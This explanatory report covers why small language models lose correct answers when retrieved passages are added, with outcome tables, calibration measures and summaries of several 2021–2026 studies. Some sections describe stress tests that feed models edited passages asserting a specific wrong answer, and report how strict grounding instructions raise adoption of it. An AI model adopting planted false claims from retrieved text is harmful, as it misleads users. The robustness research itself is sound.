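# Why small language models give up correct answers when retrieved text is added

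## Retrieval, known questions and the four ways an answer can change

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions by combining a language model with a search system. The search system finds a few passages that resemble the question in a document collection, such as Wikipedia or a company's files, and adds them to the model's input text, or prompt. This often raises accuracy because the passages can contain facts that the model could not have supplied. But a model that answers a question correctly on its own sometimes answers it wrongly when the passages are added. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in small models (here, those with up to about 9 billion parameters), and they disagree more about why. They disagree partly because they count different things.

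### Answering from memory and answering from passages

A language model computes the probability that each token (a word or a piece of a word) comes next in a text. To answer a question, it picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Without retrieved text, all its information about the world comes from its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training has adjusted to fit a very large body of text. The parameters don't contain a list of facts that anyone could look up. Given the question "Of which European country is fado the national music?", a model produces "Portugal" because training made that token probable after those words. An answer produced with no passages in the prompt is a *closed-book answer*, and researchers call the information it draws on *parametric knowledge*.

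Retrieval adds steps before the model answers. The operator splits the document collection into passages and indexes them ahead of time. When a question arrives, a program called a retriever scores the passages against it, either by the words they share, as the older method BM25 does, or by comparing lists of numbers that a neural network computes for the question and each passage. The system then adds the top few passages to the prompt, usually with an instruction to use them. The model works as it did before, with the same parameters, but its probabilities now depend on a longer text.

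The retriever's score measures resemblance, so a passage on Iberian folk music may rank first for the fado question even if it mentions Spain six times and Portugal never. Saying that a model "gives up" a correct answer is shorthand for a comparison between two runs, one with the passages and one without. The model does not start with a closed-book answer and then revise it, because an ordinary RAG system produces no closed-book answer unless someone runs the model a second time without the passages.

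Developers pair small models with retrieval so that they can run them on edge devices such as phones, keep costs down, and protect privacy by keeping an organisation's documents on its own hardware (Pandey, 2026, *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*). A small model holds fewer facts, and retrieval is meant to make up the difference. Early evidence for this comes from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues, 2023), which tested ten models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects of widely varying fame. On the 4,000 questions about the most obscure subjects, a model of 2.7 billion parameters with one retrieved paragraph beat a much larger GPT-3 model that answered from memory. Size alone made little difference on those questions, as GPT-3 got 19% of them right and a 6-billion-parameter model about 15%.

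### The outcome table

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions closed-book and gets 400 right. Those 400 are its *known questions*. When it answers all 1,000 again with retrieved passages in the prompt, it gets 100 of the 400 known questions wrong and 120 of the other 600 right. (The numbers are invented.) Every question falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model got it right without the passages and whether it got it right with them.

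| | Right with passages | Wrong with passages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 300 (kept) | 100 (lost) | 400 |
| Wrong closed-book | 120 (rescued) | 480 (still wrong) | 600 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

The *harm rate* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly closed-book but wrongly with passages, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The *rescue rate* is the share that changes from wrong to correct, here 12%. Both terms come from *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026). The *net effect* is the rescue rate minus the harm rate, here 2 percentage points, and equals the change in overall accuracy, from 40% to 42%. The *loss rate* divides the same 100 lost answers by the 400 known questions, so it is 25% even though overall accuracy rises.

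An evaluation that reports only accuracy before and after retrieval cannot reveal this, because

accuracy with passages = closed-book accuracy + rescue rate − harm rate,

and any two rates that differ by 2 points give the same result. A rise from 40% to 42% is what one would see if the model had lost nothing and rescued 20 questions. One would also see it if the model had lost all 400 known answers and rescued 420 others. The loss rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

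Dong and colleagues found a pattern close to the invented case in a real experiment. They gave Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, about 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a widely used trivia dataset, first closed-book and then with five passages from Wikipedia. Retrieval changed many answers, but accuracy rose only from 54.1% to 55.5% because the rescue rate of 14.7% and the harm rate of 13.2% nearly cancelled out. Dividing the harm rate by closed-book accuracy gives a loss rate of about 24%.

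Harm rate and loss rate can rank two datasets in opposite orders. On Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into Google, the same model with the same Wikipedia index had a harm rate of 8.4%, compared with 13.2% on TriviaQA. The harm rate was lower because the model had answered only 23.7% of the Natural Questions queries correctly before retrieval, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. Its loss rate was higher, at about 35% compared with 24% on TriviaQA.

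This matters particularly for small models, which know less. Write *k* for the share of questions a model knows, *l* for its loss rate, and *r* for the share of its unknown questions that passages rescue. Then

net effect = (1 − *k*) × *r* − *k* × *l*.

In the invented example, the net change in accuracy is 0.6 × 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.02. Suppose a weaker model knows 10% of the questions and loses half of them. This lowers its accuracy by only 5 points, and it breaks even if passages help it correctly answer about one in eighteen of the questions it did not know. Accuracy can therefore stay flat or rise even when the loss rate is very high, and this happens more easily the less a model knows.

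The best measure depends on the decision. Someone who must turn retrieval on or off for all questions should look at the net effect. Someone who can decide question by question should look at the harm rate, which is the most accuracy that doing so could gain over always retrieving. In the example, perfect choices would keep the 100 lost answers as well as the 120 rescued ones, raising accuracy from 42% to 52%. The loss rate is the best measure for studying why models drop correct answers, because it excludes questions the model got wrong without retrieval.

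### Names for the same measures in published work

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, calls the loss rate the "parametric override rate". It is the share of questions the model answers correctly without passages that it answers wrongly with them. She counts only these questions because an error on any other question might have happened anyway, so it can't be attributed to the passages. Pandey's "distraction effect" is the fall in accuracy on known questions, in percentage points. Accuracy on known questions is 100% by definition before retrieval, so the distraction effect and the loss rate have the same value. For example, if accuracy falls to 75%, the distraction effect is 25 points and the loss rate is 25%.

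"Misleading rate" is narrower than loss rate. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models with misleading passages, which support a specific wrong answer, and counts a known question only if the model adopts that answer. Suppose a model knows 400 answers and loses 100 of them when given misleading passages. If it gives the passage's wrong answer in 60 of those cases and something else, or a refusal, in the other 40, its loss rate is 25% and its misleading rate is 15%. A misleading rate can never exceed the loss rate from the same run, so comparing one study's misleading rate with another's loss rate can make the first model look more robust than it is.

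Each model has its own set of known questions, which makes all of these measures harder to compare between models. In Yigit-Sert's experiment, GPT-4o answered 74 of 100 questions correctly closed-book, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered 49 of the same 100. If the 25 extra questions are ones that even GPT-4o recalls less reliably, its test is harder than Llama's. Two models with the same loss rate are therefore not necessarily equally robust.

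### Early work on conflicts between memory and passages

The first systematic study of such conflicts examined the opposite failure, in which a model repeats the answer it learned in training instead of following the passage it is given. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that contained the right answer and replaced it with another name, so that one passage had the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of on Germany. Models still gave the learned answer up to 20% of the time with one training set and up to 75% with another, and larger models did so more often. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested genuine documents that corrected a model's mistakes. Their models repeated the wrong closed-book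 answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the question set.

When a passage contradicts a model's closed-book answer, the model should keep that answer only if the passage is wrong. Longpre and colleagues were concerned with facts that change after training, where the passage is right. Mallen and colleagues found that retrieval helped with obscure subjects but could hurt on famous ones, whose facts the model had already memorised. For their strongest GPT-3 model, they published an outcome table like the one above, in which 24% of questions were right with and without retrieval, 10% were lost, 17% were rescued and 49% were wrong both ways. That is a gain of 7 points and a loss rate of about 29%. These models are long out of date, and later sections cover current findings.

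### Confidence, calibration and ranking

Mallen and colleagues addressed the problem by retrieving only when the subject of the question was obscure enough. Most later methods base the decision on the model instead. A *confidence gate* keeps the closed-book answer when the model's confidence in it is above some threshold, and retrieves passages otherwise. Whether this can work depends on how well the model's confidence predicts that its answer is correct.

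The most direct measure of a model's confidence in an answer comes from the token probabilities. If an answer has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the probability of the whole answer is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.68. Long answers score low on this measure merely because they are long, so researchers often take the geometric mean per token, here 0.88, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Wording also affects the result, because the model divides its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" even though they are the same answer. To correct for this, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers and group them by meaning. One can also ask the model to state a percentage, or ask it whether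 its answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". These methods can give different results, so it matters which one a study uses.

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and actual accuracy. In the standard illustration, from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 gets 80 of them right. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

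ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|.

Suppose that the 1,000 closed-book answers from the example fall into just two groups.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 320 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 600 | 80 | 0.13 | 0.57 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.57, or about 0.40, which is very poor. The model's average confidence is 80%, but only 40% of its answers are correct.

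The confidence figures are still useful, since most of the correct answers are in the confident group and most of the wrong ones are in the other. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as how often you would win a bet that the correct answer in such a pair has the higher confidence. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, a correct answer comes from the confident group with probability 320/400 and a wrong one from the other group with probability 520/600, so the correct answer has higher confidence 69% of the time. The two tie 28% of the time, and adding half of that to 69% gives an AUROC of 0.83.

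So a model can rank its answers well and still be badly calibrated. Changing the two groups' confidences to 0.80 and 0.13 would bring the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.83, because the order would stay the same. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the reverse can also happen. If the model gave all 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.40, its ECE would be zero and its AUROC would be 0.5.

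Real small models look rather like the table. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested closed-book answers to TriviaQA with the yes-or-no method. Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.829 and an ECE of 0.255, and Gemma3-4B had 0.775 and 0.411. (ECE values from different papers compare only roughly, since the result depends on how one draws the groups. Xie and colleagues used ten groups with equal numbers of answers, while others divide the scale from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals.)

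The difference matters when an operator sets the threshold for a confidence gate. In the example, an operator who tests thresholds on questions with known answers will choose one between 0.70 and 0.95, and the gate will keep 400 closed-book answers, of which 320 are right. If the operator instead takes the confidence figures literally and sets the threshold at 0.6, to keep answers with at least a 60% chance of being right, the gate will keep all 1,000, of which 600 are wrong.

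## The view that any added text displaces what a small model knows

The simplest explanation for the lost answers is that any added text, whatever it contains, makes a small model lose some of what it could do before. If so, better search would not prevent these losses. Pandey made the strongest case for this view in March 2026, with an experiment in which small models lost around half of their correct answers even when they received passages containing those answers.

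### Pandey's experiment

The experiment tested five models. Four of them, SmolLM2-360M and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, ran in a compressed form that stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. Llama-3.1-8B ran uncompressed on a smaller set of questions. The full set had 1,000, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. All passages came from 500,000 Wikipedia extracts of 100 words each, about 2% of the English Wikipedia.

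The models answered with no passages, with passages found by BM25, with passages from a neural ("dense") retriever, and with oracle passages. For the oracle condition, Pandey searched the same collection for a passage containing the text of the correct answer and placed it first. Such a passage existed for 756 of the 1,000 questions, and the main results cover only those. Ordinary retrieval found the answer much less often. The dense retriever's top five passages included it for 28% of the Natural Questions queries and 21% of the HotpotQA ones.

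Pandey then sorted the questions into known and unknown for each model, counting an answer as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly. Known questions made up 9.0% of the total for the 1.5B model, 13.6% for the 3B model and 18.5% for the 7B model. In the table, "ordinary" passages are those from the dense retriever.

| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss rate on known questions, ordinary passages | 64.0% | 53.6% | 51.2% |
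| Loss rate on known questions, oracle passages | 57.0% | 45.6% | 41.6% |
| Unknown questions answered correctly, ordinary passages | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unknown questions answered correctly, oracle passages | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |

The 360M model lost every known answer in both conditions, but it had only 11 of them, so that 100% means very little.

Even with the answer in the prompt, the 7B model got only about one unknown question in seven right. Pandey concludes that the bottleneck for small models is using passages, not finding them. (Exact matching and string-matched oracle passages both make the results look worse than they are, by an amount that a later section estimates.)

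The first two rows are the basis for the argument that *any* added text does the damage. The loss exceeded 50 points, and replacing ordinary passages with oracle ones reduced it by only 7 to 10. This difference was statistically significant only at 7B (p = 0.003, compared with 0.26 at 1.5B and 0.07 at 3B). Pandey infers that below 7B the presence of text causes the loss, regardless of its quality.

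The lack of significance does not justify that conclusion. The saving was similar in all three models, at 7.0, 8.0 and 9.6 points. The 7B model had about twice as many known questions as the 1.5B model, so its test could detect a smaller difference. Even p = 0.003 narrowly misses the 0.002 threshold Pandey set to account for 24 comparisons.

The design also had no condition with neutral or unrelated text. Every passage either came from a search for the question or contained the answer, so the results can't show whether any added text has this effect or only text that resembles the question. Other experiments, described below, can distinguish the two.

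### The net effect and the break-even point

For the 7B model with ordinary passages, Pandey calculates the net effect as

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 ≈ −3 points.

With oracle passages the sum becomes 0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6, a gain of 4.2 points.

With ordinary retrieval, the 7B model would break even if it lost about 35% of its known answers instead of 51%, since the rescues add 6.5 points and 6.5 ÷ 0.185 is about 35. The same calculation for the other models gives the following results.

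| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net effect, ordinary passages | −1.6 | −1.9 | −3.0 |
| Net effect, oracle passages | +4.0 | +4.9 | +4.2 |
| Loss rate at which ordinary passages break even | 47% | 39% | 35% |

The 7B model has the lowest loss rate of the three but the worst net effect, because it has more known answers to lose. In all three models, passage quality determines whether retrieval produces a net gain or a net loss, though better passages may do little to prevent the loss of known answers.

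Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern on 200 questions from Natural Questions, where its accuracy fell from 24.0% closed-book to 17.5% with the dense retriever and 16.5% with BM25. Pandey did not split these questions into known and unknown, but the net fall of 6.5 points with the dense retriever means that the model lost at least 27% of its known answers (6.5 ÷ 24.0), and more if the passages helped it answer any questions it had missed. This makes it unlikely that compression or a quirk of Qwen2.5 fully explains the pattern, although an 8B model in another experiment did much better with good passages, as a later section describes.

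### What the models wrote instead

Pandey used automatic rules to sort all 2,588 wrong answers that the four compressed models gave when shown oracle passages. The examples here come from the 3B model.

- *Irrelevant output* made up 61% of the 7B model's failures, 73% of the 3B model's and 64% of the 1.5B model's. When the question was which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the model described the peninsula as a body of water between the North Sea and the Baltic.
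- *Refusal* made up 24% at 7B, 7% at 3B and 20% at 1.5B. The model replied that it could not determine from the context who wrote the music for *Phantom of the Opera*, though the passage named Andrew Lloyd Webber.
- *Wrong entity* made up 8% at 3B. The model gave Liam Neeson, the film's star, as the director of *Schindler's List*.

Most of the remaining failures were correct or partly correct answers inside longer sentences.

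Pandey takes the large share of irrelevant output as a sign that the models ignore the passages. This is limited evidence about lost answers, because the count mixes known and unknown questions. The accuracy figures imply that fewer than one in ten of the 2,588 failures were on known questions, so the shares mostly describe how small models fail at questions they could not answer anyway. The irrelevant output also fits poorly with the claim that the models ignore the passages, since a model that ignored a passage would give its closed-book answer.

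### Three prompts

One objection is that the prompt told the models to answer from the context, so Pandey tested three wordings of the prompt on the 3B model, using 200 questions and the dense retriever.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forced: answer based on the context | 12.0% |
| Permissive: use the context only if it helps, otherwise rely on your own knowledge | 12.5% |
| Minimal: passages appended as reference material, with no instruction | 9.0% |
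| No retrieval | 19.5% |

When the prompt allowed the model to ignore the passages, it answered one more question correctly out of 200. Even on questions where the passages contained the answer, it scored 28.6% with this prompt, compared with 37.1% without passages. If the instruction were the whole cause, removing it should have restored more of the lost accuracy. But this result comes from one model and three prompt wordings, and the next section covers instructions in more detail.

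### How added text could weaken an answer

Pandey suggests that longer prompts may spread the model's attention too thinly, or that small models may favour whatever comes early in the prompt, but did not test either idea directly. Both concern *attention*, the operation that moves information between positions in a text. A model of 7 billion parameters has about a thousand attention heads. When the model is about to produce a token, each head scores every earlier token and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

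share of a token = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens.

The head then collects information from each token in proportion to its share. Because the shares have a fixed total, any share the passages receive leaves less for the other tokens.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in the question about fado, one head's exp(score) is 100 for the token "fado" and 1 for each of 50 other tokens in the prompt. "Fado" gets 100/150, or 67%. Now add 700 tokens of passages. If each of them also counts for 1, the share of "fado" drops to 100/850, or 12%, and the head carries much less of the information that makes "Portugal" likely. But if each counts for only 0.01, the share stays at 64%. Five added tokens that score as high as "fado" would alone cut it to 15%. By this arithmetic, long text can displace an answer, but whether it does depends on how high the added tokens score.

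Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this view in five models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to supply the code at the end. Liu surrounded the sentence with either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or other sentences of the same form, some of which gave a different code for the river. With neutral filler, four of the five models stayed at 97% to 100% accuracy up to about 4,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 96% or above up to 32,000. With competing sentences, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and beyond. In shorter prompts, nearly all of the loss came from sentences that gave a different code for the same item. The attention left on the correct sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in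 the loss, compared with 2% to 8% for length.

This supports the attention mechanism and counts against the idea that any added text triggers it. But the test involves finding a fact in the prompt, and recalling one from the parameters might be easier to disrupt.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, studied recall directly, mostly in models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They put an unrelated sentence before a prompt such as "The capital of Germany is" and measured the change in the logit of "Berlin", which is the raw score the model gives that token before converting scores into probabilities. "Computers are useful" lowered the logit by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, though neither sentence suggests another capital. If no other logit changed, a fall of 1.1 would reduce a probability of 90% to 75%, and a fall of 2.3 would reduce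 it to 47%.

They then traced how this happens. The information the model had gathered at the word "Germany" stayed intact, but some attention heads shifted part of their attention from the question to the added sentence. These heads added more information about computers to the position where the answer forms, and carried over less support for "Berlin" from the question. Blocking about ten such heads from reading the added text recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distracting text, averaged over four reasoning and reading tasks. This is the best mechanistic evidence that text can weaken a correct answer without contradicting it.

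The same measurements show that the effect depends on the kind of text. The single word "Calculator" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by only 0.2, but the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8, presumably because it shows the model what sort of answer to give. The meaning of added words also affects how much they raise their own logits. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) report in *Better and Worse with Scale* that, in a model of only 111 million parameters, a false statement about the question raised the logit of the wrong answer it contained by 9.7, while a random word raised its own logit by 0.8.

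### Length by itself

Added text may also interfere with a model's answers even if the model doesn't attend to it, because inserting a passage moves the tokens on either side farther apart. In most current models, the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. If large distances were rare in training, the model's computations may become less reliable at those distances, even if every token in between is blank.

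In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length alone. They took short problems that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B could mostly solve and padded them to as many as 30,000 tokens. Some of the problems came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that relies heavily on stored knowledge. When essays separated these problems from their answer options, Llama could still recite 97% of the problems word for word at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell from 63% to 39%. When whitespace replaced the essays, accuracy fell by 20 points. Finally, they *masked* the padding, so that the model could not attend to it and only the distance remained, and accuracy still fell by 21 points for Llama and 12 for Mistral.

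They also checked whether position could explain the result. When they moved the whitespace to the start, leaving the whole problem together at the end, Llama still lost 19 points on MMLU at the greatest length. A preference for early tokens might explain that loss, but it can't explain the losses when the problem came first, because it should have helped there.

With whitespace added to the same questions, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 4 points, though a Claude model of the time lost up to 68. Shortening the prompt again helped Mistral. Its accuracy on maths problems padded to about 26,000 tokens rose from 36% to 67% when it first recited the relevant text and then solved the problem from the recitation alone.

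Liu replicated the masking result on MMLU with two other models, which lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens, but disputes what it means. In the secret-code task, masking 32,000 tokens of filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. Masking leaves a long gap between positions with no text in it, which never occurs in training, so it may create a problem that ordinary long text does not. At about 4,000 tokens, the same model scored 59.1% on MMLU with no filler and 57.5% with neutral filler, but 36.0% with whitespace, which is also unlike ordinary text. Liu did not test visible filler on MMLU beyond that length, so these results do not rule out the drop that Du and colleagues found with essays at 7,500 tokens and more.

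The losses of 42% to 64% in Pandey's experiment must have some main cause other than prompt length. Five passages of 100 words come to well under 1,000 tokens, and the shortest padding that Du and colleagues tried was 3,750 tokens. At that length, with the padding masked, Llama lost 11 points on MMLU and Mistral lost 5.

### Unrelated text at the length of real passages

The most direct test of whether the mere presence of text causes the harm would be to add unrelated passages of ordinary length. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (Mahadi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition in a study of six models with 0.8 billion to about 5 billion parameters. The models answered 199 multiple-choice questions from Bangladesh's bar examination with no legal text, with retrieved sections of law (up to 2,000 characters), or with irrelevant legal text of the same length. An answer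 counted as correct only if the model chose correctly in all four orderings of the options.

In English, irrelevant text lowered the accuracy of every model, by 1.0 to 4.6 points. The two smallest lost a large share of their correct answers. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 8.5% to 4.0%, losing at least half of them, and Qwen3.5-0.8B fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, losing at least 40%. For the four larger models, the net loss was 7% to 12% of their correct answers. The actual losses could be larger, since some wrong answers may have become right. The numbers of questions are small (8.5% is 17 questions), and in Bangla the irrelevant text left one model's accuracy unchanged and raised that of four others.

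Adding retrieved legal text raised the accuracy of all six models in English. The strongest model improved from 28.1% to 50.8% with the better retriever. Some evidence supports the claim that any added text displaces answers in models of about 1 billion parameters or less. In models with 2 billion or more, unrelated text seems to do modest harm, and what the text contains matters far more than whether text is added.

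### When the prompt already supplies the answer

*Towards an Efficient, Customizable, and Accessible AI Tutor* (Hevia, Arredondo and Kumar, 2025) describes a project to build a biology tutor that runs offline on cheap hardware. SmolLM2-1.7B correctly answered 41.0% of the high-school and college biology questions in MMLU without added text, but only 33.0% when given the two most similar textbook extracts of 300 tokens each. A drop of 8 points from 41 means the model lost at least 19% of the answers it had been getting right.

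To see whether the extracts acted as noise, they put the correct answer itself in the prompt.

| SmolLM2-1.7B | Without extracts | With two extracts |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 41.0% | 33.0% |
| Question and the correct option's letter | 95.8% | 73.1% |
| Question and the correct option's text | 50.4% | 29.5% |

The model barely needed to know any biology with the answer letter in the prompt, yet adding 600 tokens of textbook still lowered its score by 23 points. Neither a gap in knowledge nor a failure to find the right passage can explain that drop. It is good evidence that extra text interferes with how a model of this size processes a prompt, but it does not prove that *any* text would do so, since the extracts were closely related to the question and full of terms that might match the wrong options.

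Another test by Hevia and colleagues hints that competition matters. They replaced the textbook with a database of the test questions, each with its correct answer. The model scored 58.8% when it received the single most similar entry and 30.8% when it received the two most similar. They attribute the drop to sensitivity to longer contexts, but the second entry added only a sentence or two. That entry was also another question in the same format, labelled with its own correct answer, which makes it very similar to the competing text that caused the harm in Liu's experiment.

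### Answers that repeated text cannot move

In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case of added text in six models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. After a question, they added a sentence asserting a particular answer and repeated it up to 1,000 times. Some answers changed almost at once, others changed only after many repetitions, and some never changed. If added text simply displaced what a model knows, enough of it should change any answer.

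Their explanation is that attention takes a weighted average, so once copies of the sentence fill nearly all of the prompt, one more copy hardly changes the result. Hu and colleagues proved that, in an idealised model with no limit on prompt length, the internal state used to predict the next token settles to a fixed value as the number of copies grows. Enough repetition will therefore change the model's answer if the asserted answer scores higher than the original one at that fixed value, but no amount of repetition will change it if the asserted answer scores lower.

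They estimated this quantity from each model's internals and used its sign to predict the effect of repetition. When the asserted answer was wrong and the original answer was right, the predictions for 1,000 repetitions were correct 80% of the time on average, ranging from 71% for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 86% for Qwen3-4B.

This is a problem for the simplest form of the displacement view. As the number of copies grows, the question's share of attention shrinks towards zero, so if reduced attention were enough to lose an answer, every answer would eventually be lost. Repeating a claim is cruder than adding a set of retrieved passages, and the experiment doesn't show how many known answers would survive ordinary retrieval. But it does suggest that the loss rates of 42% to 64% in Pandey's table average over answers that a little added text would displace and answers that would survive almost any addition.

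## The view that the model is following its instructions

A RAG prompt usually tells the model to answer from the passages, as Pandey's default prompt did. Canedo (2026) writes in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* that a stricter wording, which limits the model to the supplied facts, is common in research and in deployed systems. If the passages lack the answer or give a wrong one, a model that follows the prompt has to drop its closed-book answer. On this view, the prompt is as responsible for the loss as the model is, and a different prompt should recover many of the answers. The obvious test is to keep the question and the passages fixed and change only the instruction.

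### Strict and Soft instructions

Zhou and colleagues tested fifteen systems. In passages that supported the correct answer, they edited one assertion to support a particular wrong answer of the same type. Each system answered under two instructions, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Under the Strict instruction, systems were to treat the documents as "the primary source of truth" and answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". Under the Soft instruction, they were to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts".

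In one case the correct answer was *Tomb Raider*, and the edited passage supported *Uncharted*. Llama-3-8B answered *Tomb Raider* closed-book and with the unedited passage, whichever instruction it had. With the edited passage, it answered *Tomb Raider* under the Soft instruction but switched to *Uncharted* under the Strict one.

The researchers also moved the sentence containing the answer to the beginning, middle or end of the edited passage. The fifteen systems were seven large models, four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four search agents trained with reinforcement learning. The search agents received fixed passages instead of searching. Each system's misleading rate covers only its own known questions.

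Strict produced a higher misleading rate than Soft in every system, at every position and on all three question sets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and SearchQA, which pairs questions with search-engine results). The gap, averaged over systems and positions, ranged from 10.9 to 13.5 points across the question sets. The table gives the misleading rates of the four small models, averaged over the three positions. The medical questions are 1,000 multiple-choice items from the US licensing examination.

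| | TriviaQA, Strict | TriviaQA, Soft | Medical, Strict | Medical, Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.3% | 26.0% | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.1% | 26.4% | 44.2% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 22.7% | 38.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34.3% | 22.9% | 36.9% | 20.6% |

On 1,000 questions from the Chinese medical examination, the gap for these four models was 15 to 21 points, and all fifteen systems again did worse with Strict than with Soft.

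Switching from Strict to Soft reduced how often the small models adopted the edited answer by about a third on TriviaQA and about two-fifths on the English medical questions. The remaining adoptions happened even though the prompt told the model to prefer its own knowledge. This could still fit the instruction view, because Soft covers only "well-known facts", so a model that follows an edited passage about something obscure may be complying. But the models did not follow Strict very closely either. On TriviaQA they gave the edited answer in 33% to 42% of cases, whereas full compliance would have meant giving it nearly every time.

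The effect persisted when the instructions were reworded. Zhou and colleagues rewrote each instruction twice and tested all the versions on two models, using 300 questions for each model. The gap ranged from 10.8 to 11.6 points in one model and from 7.8 to 9.3 in the other.

The position of the edited answer also mattered. Under Strict, the average misleading rate on TriviaQA was 37.0% with the answer at the end of the passage, 31.4% at the beginning and 30.3% in the middle, and the other two question sets had the same order. Compliance alone does not explain this, because the instruction gives a document the same authority wherever the answer appears in it. Only the effect of the end position is well supported, however. In a separate check under Strict, two models adopted the edited answer more often when it was at the end than in either other position, but the difference between beginning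 and middle was within the margin of error, as were all the differences under Soft. Individual models also depart from the average order. For example, Gemma-2-9B's rate on TriviaQA under Strict was lower with the answer at the beginning (28.8%) than in the middle (33.1%).

### What a strict instruction gains

One possible defense of a strict instruction is that it makes a model accept corrections. Zhou and colleagues checked this in an audit of two 8B models in 4-bit form, using 500 TriviaQA questions and 13,000 answers in all. They measured how often each model adopted the edited answer on questions it had known, and how often unedited passages led it to the correct answer on questions it had missed.

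| | Llama-3-8B, Soft | Llama-3-8B, Strict | Qwen3-8B, Soft | Qwen3-8B, Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions, edited answer adopted | 50.5% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 63.8% |
| Missed questions, corrected by unedited passages | 72.4% | 70.4% | 72.9% | 73.0% |

The strict instruction raised harmful adoption when a passage was wrong by 14.0 points in Llama (95% confidence interval 11.1 to 17.0) and by 9.7 points in Qwen (6.8 to 12.6). It brought no measurable benefit when the passage was right, as corrections changed by −2.1 and +0.1 points, both compatible with zero. This agrees with the main experiment, where the accuracy of the four small models on TriviaQA with unedited passages differed by at most 1.5 points between the two instructions.

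The audit also gives reason to doubt that a better prompt will solve the problem. Under Soft, both models still adopted the edited answer on more than half of their known questions, about twice the rate in the main experiment. The audit used different questions, passages and model compression, any of which could explain the higher rate. The instruction had a similar effect in both experiments, but more harm remained under Soft in the audit.

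### When the passages lack the answer

Edited passages are a special case. Ordinary searches often return text that does not contain the answer, and a strict instruction to use only the retrieved text then leaves the model with no answer it is allowed to give.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B on questions about well-known subjects. The prompt told it to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and to reply "Not enough information" if the context was insufficient. Each condition had 147 runs.

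| | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 83.7% | 0% |
| Retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Three true passages on other topics | 0% | 100% |

Clean retrieved passages therefore lowered accuracy by about six points. The model lost eight questions it had answered correctly closed-book, and Fasolino reports that these were the ones on which the search had missed. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them.

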